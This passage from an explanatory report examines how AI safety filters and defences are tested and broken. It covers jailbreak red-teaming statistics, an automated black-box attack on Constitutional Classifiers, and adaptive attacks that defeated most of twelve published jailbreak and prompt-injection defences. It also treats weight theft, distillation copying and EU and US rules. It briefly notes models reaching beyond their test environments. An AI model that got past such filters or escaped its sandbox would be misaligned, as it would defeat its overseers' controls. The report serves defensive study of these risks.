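This result offers limited reassurance. If the true success rate were 0.1%, another 3,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of including at least one success. A company with millions of users can expect far more attempts than any red team makes.

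It is also better to apply the rule to people than to hours, if the people worked separately, because one person's attempts resemble each other and Anthropic's 3,000 hours are therefore not 3,000 independent attempts. None of 183 participants succeeded, so up to 1.6% of similar people might. At that rate, up to five or six of the 339 people in the public challenge could have found a universal jailbreak. One person did and another came close. Counting people thus gave a better indication of the risk than counting hours, though this is only a rough check because the two tests used different questions.

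Comparisons between very low rates are uncertain too. If the final version of the filters had been no better than the earlier design, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues' figures therefore suggest that robustness improved but do not establish it, especially since the rewards and questions also changed between tests.

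The calculation is invalid when attackers learn from each attempt. For the linear classifier described at the start, an attacker who could see the score needed 3,073 queries to work out every weight. None of those queries changed the classification, so a tester would have counted 3,073 failures and put the success rate below 0.1%. The next query, using all the weights, would have been certain to succeed.

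Language-model services do not usually reveal their filters' scores, but an attack can be developed without them. In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated method that needs to know only whether the filter blocked each attempt. The institute believes this was the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* explains that the method works through a series of easier targets, choosing tests that reveal small improvements. The finished attack is hard to stop in a single conversation, but developing it sets off the filters many times.

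The defender can therefore watch for the failures. If the operator of the linear classifier closed an account after 100 suspicious queries, the attacker would have learned about 3% of the weights. This works only if the operator can link accounts that belong to the same attacker.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Anthropic's filters did unusually well for the field. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences for language models, most of which were originally reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page that a model reads on a user's behalf.

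| Kind of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% |
| Training on attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the other |
| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | 95% for one, above 80% for the other |

The automated attacks proposed a prompt, observed the result and used it to improve the next prompt. They had a 100% success rate against circuit breakers, the method described in the previous section. Another defence let through only 2% of a standard set of existing attacks, but 96% of attacks designed to beat it.

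Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected group of defences and tasks, the participants collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This shows that a company should not rely on automated testing alone. A typical person may still do no better than the automated search, because hundreds of people together had more chances to find a successful attack.

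A red-team report that lists no successful attacks is hard to interpret unless it states who the attackers were, what they knew about the defence, how long they had and whether they could adapt their attacks. Nasr and colleagues write that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

Their study did not measure how hard each defence would be to break in practice. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, gave the automated attack the filters' confidence scores, and did not test Constitutional Classifiers. For a company that can watch its users and update its filters, a defence that takes days to break is much better than one that takes minutes, even though both eventually fail.

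The time an attacker needs to jailbreak a model is a more useful measure than whether the attack succeeds. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes UK AISI's tests, in which every leading model was vulnerable, but the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. This difference fits the way companies use filters. The first filters Anthropic deployed, with Claude Opus 4, covered only biological weapons.

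### Keeping the weights secret

A thief who has the weights can run the model without the filters and fine-tune away its refusals, as anyone can with an open-weight model. Anthropic therefore combines the filters with measures against theft, as described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It introduced both in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. It also acknowledged that its red-teaming standard might be impossible to meet if it released the weights or let untrusted users fine-tune the model freely.

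Anthropic describes more than 100 new security controls. Employees who need access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Their access expires automatically. Staff computers block programs that the company has not approved. An unusual measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

This limit relies on the model's size and would not protect a small secret such as Gmail's scrambling key. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. A thief could copy it in under three hours at 100 megabytes per second, but would need nearly 12 days at one megabyte per second, which gives the company much longer to notice. These speeds are illustrative, since Anthropic does not publish its limits and calls them preliminary. A thief could also halve the time by storing each parameter less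 precisely.

Anthropic says it designed the protections against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. They do not cover employees who have access to the weights or can request it, or states that target the company specifically.

In a 2024 report on securing model weights for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out a wider range of threats. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, lists 38 distinct ways to steal weights and five levels of security. According to the talk *Security*, the first level stops amateurs, the third deals with organised criminals and insiders, and the fifth is for a developer that is a state's top target. Anthropic's 2025 measures aim for roughly the middle of this range.

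Two proposals have since extended this work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out detailed requirements for the highest level. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to technical know-how, which limits on data transfer cannot contain because an employee can give it away in a short conversation. Neither proposal shows that any developer has reached the level it describes.

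Raff and colleagues' advice to use robust training after a theft has the same limit here as for open-weight models. Robust training could protect customers of the original service from prompt injections designed on the stolen copy, but it would hardly slow down a thief who retrained that copy for their own use. Against such a thief, preventing the theft matters much more than robust training.

### Copying a model through its answers

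A competitor can also copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another, which is a normal way to make a smaller version of one's own model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million. MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

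That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, so a per-account limit strict enough to work would annoy ordinary customers. Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of similar prompts. Banning accounts one by one did not work well because the services that resold access replaced each banned account. The same services could help someone developing a jailbreak spread failed attempts across many accounts.

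Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and used the case to argue for export controls on chips. It identified the companies mainly from its own records, although it says industry partners confirmed some of the activity. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where improper copying ends and standard industry practice begins. Wider accusations followed in September, when the NSA, FBI and CISA said six firms based in China had copied from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026).

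The reasoning that a model writes before its answer is more useful than other output to someone training a copy, because it shows how the model solved the problem. In October, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) described a flaw in an OpenAI system that let researchers move this reasoning from one model to another. The flaw could have made distillation cheaper.

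A distilled copy could in principle serve as a surrogate for transfer attacks, as the copy of Proofpoint's spam filter did. Anthropic does not address this possibility, but a copy would probably help only modestly. The companies collected answers about programming, reasoning and tool use, and Anthropic thinks their models are unlikely to have kept Claude's safeguards. A copy that never learned to refuse is of little use for testing ways to overcome refusals. It also lacks the filters, which are separate from the model. An attacker would have to copy those by observing what they block and allow, and UK AISI's method shows that someone who can observe those decisions may not need a surrogate.

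Copies might be more useful for prompt injection, where the attacker wants the original model to follow hidden instructions during ordinary work. The copy has learned to do similar work in a similar way, so it may make some of the same mistakes. A developer could test this by building attacks on a distilled copy of its own model and measuring how many also work on the original.

The copy can also do harm without any attack on the original. If a company publishes it as an open-weight model, users can get much of the original's skill without its filters or monitoring. The original's filters limit what a copier can collect, since an answer about biological weapons that Claude never completes cannot become training data. They don't provide this limit for programming, because the answers that teach a copy to write good software also teach it skills a hacker can use.

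## What laws and standards ask for

Anthropic decided for itself how to test its filters and guard its weights, as OpenAI did when it tested gpt-oss before release. Laws and standards now limit that freedom a little. The main ones require testing, or protection that suits the risk, but they mostly leave the method to the company, and none requires robust training by name. The main binding law is the EU's AI Act. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* explains that the Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that put AI systems on the EU market.

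### Article 15: resistance to attack

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires "high-risk" systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. These systems include those used in credit assessment, employment, law enforcement and medical devices.

Lawyers and machine-learning researchers can misunderstand each other over the word "robustness". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that researchers use it for resistance to both deliberate attacks and natural changes in the data. In Article 15 of the Act, the paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, which a supplier may address with backup or fail-safe plans. The next paragraph, on cybersecurity, covers adversarial examples. A supplier could therefore meet the robustness requirement without any robust training.

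The cybersecurity paragraph requires systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. The protection must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, it must include measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, including poisoning and adversarial examples. Robust training helps prevent attacks, audits help detect them, and retraining is one way to respond. The Commission's plain-language summary, which has no legal force, mentions only measures to prevent attacks and leaves out "where appropriate", so it makes the rule look stricter than it is.

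Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum robust accuracy. Suppliers must declare their system's accuracy, and Article 13 requires the instructions to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity for which they tested it. But measured robustness depends on the attack used in the test, so a supplier could choose a weak attack and truthfully report a high figure. The Commission must encourage common benchmarks, which would make a weak attack harder to hide.

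Article 15 does not treat white-box access separately. It requires protection that suits the circumstances, and the attacker's access matters only as one of those circumstances. A supplier might argue that a customer who takes apart an app on their own phone is an authorised user and so falls outside the rule. That reading would be risky, because permission to use an app does not include permission to manipulate its decisions.

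### Later deadlines and a missing standard

Suppliers don't have to comply with Article 15 yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to National Law Review, the deadline for stand-alone systems, such as those for credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* gives 2 August 2028.

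The Commission proposed the delay partly because the technical standards were late. A supplier that follows a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard written at the Commission's request, is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The standard on cybersecurity for AI, prEN 18282, is still a draft. It could settle much of what Article 15 leaves open if the final version specifies which attacks a supplier must test and how much to assume the attacker knows. If it only requires a documented process, two suppliers could follow it equally well and sell models that differ greatly in how easy they are to fool.

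### Article 55: adversarial testing

Article 55 is almost the reverse of Article 15, because it requires a particular kind of test but no particular result. It has applied since 2 August 2025 to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable language models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four duties:

- evaluate the model with standard methods that reflect the state of the art, including documented adversarial testing;
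- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Adversarial testing under the Act is much closer to red-teaming than to measuring robust accuracy, because its purpose is to find and reduce systemic risks. The Act defines these as large-scale risks from a model's most advanced capabilities, for example to public health or security. Testing whether a novice can get help with a biological weapon clearly qualifies, while testing whether a shop's assistant can be tricked into approving a false refund probably does not, even if both tests use the same jailbreak.

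The "state of the art" requirement could be hard to meet. A developer that tested only with old jailbreaks, and not with adaptive attacks, would have difficulty calling its testing state of the art.

### The Code of Practice

Developers may use an approved code of practice to show that they comply with Article 55 until a harmonised standard exists. Those that don't must show the Commission that they have another adequate means of complying. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and its safety and security chapter is more specific than the Act.

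Developers who sign the code agree to use safeguards that hold up well enough under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, and to take into account how they release the model. This comes closer than anything in Articles 15 and 55 to treating white-box access separately, since anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it. Developers can choose among safeguards, and the code's examples include filtering the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse and giving people access in stages.

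The code also requires testers to try as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. This seems to call for tests like OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss. In most cases, outside evaluators must also take part.

The security measures are meant to prevent theft of the weights. A developer must state which kinds of attacker it is protecting against, including insiders, and then control who and what can access the weights. The requirement does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download, and it ends when the developer publishes the weights. These limits make sense for preventing theft, since an attacker could download an equally or more capable model instead. But they leave companies whose products attackers can now study in private to arrange their own protection.

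### Guidance from NIST and ETSI

NIST AI 100-2, a reference taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, sets no requirements. It identifies three defences against evasion that have held up reasonably well: adversarial training, randomised smoothing (which combines a model's answers on many noisy copies of an input) and formal verification (which proves mathematically that small changes to an input cannot alter the answer). Each reduces accuracy, requires more computation or does both. Vassilev and colleagues say that building a model that is both accurate and resistant remains an unsolved problem.

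The document treats white-box attacks as a separate category but does not specify when companies should plan for them. A supplier can cite it to explain why its model is not fully robust, but that would not excuse the supplier from testing how robust the model is.

The European standards organisation ETSI has published EN 304 223, a baseline security standard for AI. It is based on a British government code, and its 13 principles run from design to the disposal of old models. Organisations that adopt it must analyse the threats to their systems, design them to withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs, and test their security before release. They must treat a major update as a new version and test it again. If outsiders can query a model, the developer needs controls such as rate limits.

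The standard has no separate requirements for models that attackers can hold, and it sets no minimum level of resistance. Its design requirement is still the nearest thing to a rule in favour of robust training, because it covers how the system is built as well as how it is tested. For many systems, a supplier could make a good argument that a server-side check satisfies this requirement.

### The American commitments

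The United States has taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

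It had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists those that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have now accepted:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

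No date is set for the auditors to finish their work.

The published descriptions of the January standards do not mention adversarial testing. The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers only to "minimum internal standards for internal controls". Each company could include adversarial testing in its own standards, but that wording does not require it.

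The accord is also mostly about harm that models might cause, rather than evasion, which is an attack on a model. Its first layer covers what models can do in areas such as biosecurity, and whether they break into other systems without being told to. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents of models reaching beyond their test environments.

The auditor could also meet the accord's terms with a weak test. According to the accord's wording in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could confirm that a filter runs on every prompt and blocks everything it flags without trying to get past it. An auditor who took "as intended" to include stopping skilled attackers would have to attack the filter. The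 value of the audits will depend heavily on which kind of audit the companies pay for.

### A fraud detector on customers' phones

Suppose a European company sells banks a small model that runs inside their phone apps and warns customers about fraudulent payment requests. A fraudster can install the app, extract the model and refine a request in private until it would raise no warning on a victim's phone. The model is a strong candidate for robust training under Raff and colleagues' rule.

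| Text | Does it bind the supplier? | What the supplier would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | No, if the model only detects financial fraud | Nothing |
| AI Act, Article 55, and the Code of Practice | No, because the model is not general-purpose | Nothing |
| NIST AI 100-2 | No | Nothing, though it helps in describing attacks and the limits of defences |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Only if the supplier adopts it or a bank's contract requires it | A threat analysis, a design meant to withstand attack, and security tests before release and after major updates |
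| White House accord | No, because the supplier did not sign it | Nothing |

The first row is the most surprising. The Act counts credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The exemption spares banks some paperwork on a useful tool, but it also removes the duty to resist adversarial examples from models that criminals have an obvious reason to attack.

General security law still applies. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties are due to apply from December 2027, requires suppliers to deliver software without known exploitable vulnerabilities. It is unclear how this applies to a model. NIST's public list of software flaws includes a weakness in Proofpoint's spam filter, so a flaw in a model can count as a vulnerability. But a red team with white-box access will nearly always find some adversarial examples, and if each one counted, probably no supplier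 could legally ship a detector.

If the supplier also sells the model's score as an input to loan decisions, the exception would probably not cover it, and Article 15 would apply from 2 December 2027. The supplier would need to explain why its protection suits an attacker who holds the model. It could not easily rely on secrecy or query limits, because the model runs offline on the attacker's own phone. The supplier should have results from white-box attacks on the compiled model, using only payment requests that would go through. If the model keeps learning from its own decisions, the supplier must also stop missed frauds from entering the training data as legitimate payments, because Article 15 requires it to limit such feedback loops.

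The cost model could help the supplier justify its choice. Suppose 0.1% of requests are attacks, which always fool the normal model and fool the robust one 30% of the time. If a missed fraud does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, robust training is worth a loss of up to 7 percentage points of accuracy, leaving training costs aside. If it lowered accuracy by only 3 points, the supplier would have trouble arguing that it was inappropriate. If a missed fraud does only 10 times as much harm, the limit falls to 0.7 points, and the supplier could reasonably rely on red-teaming and a second check on the bank's server. The harm from a missed fraud should include what customers lose, even when neither the bank nor the supplier has to repay them.
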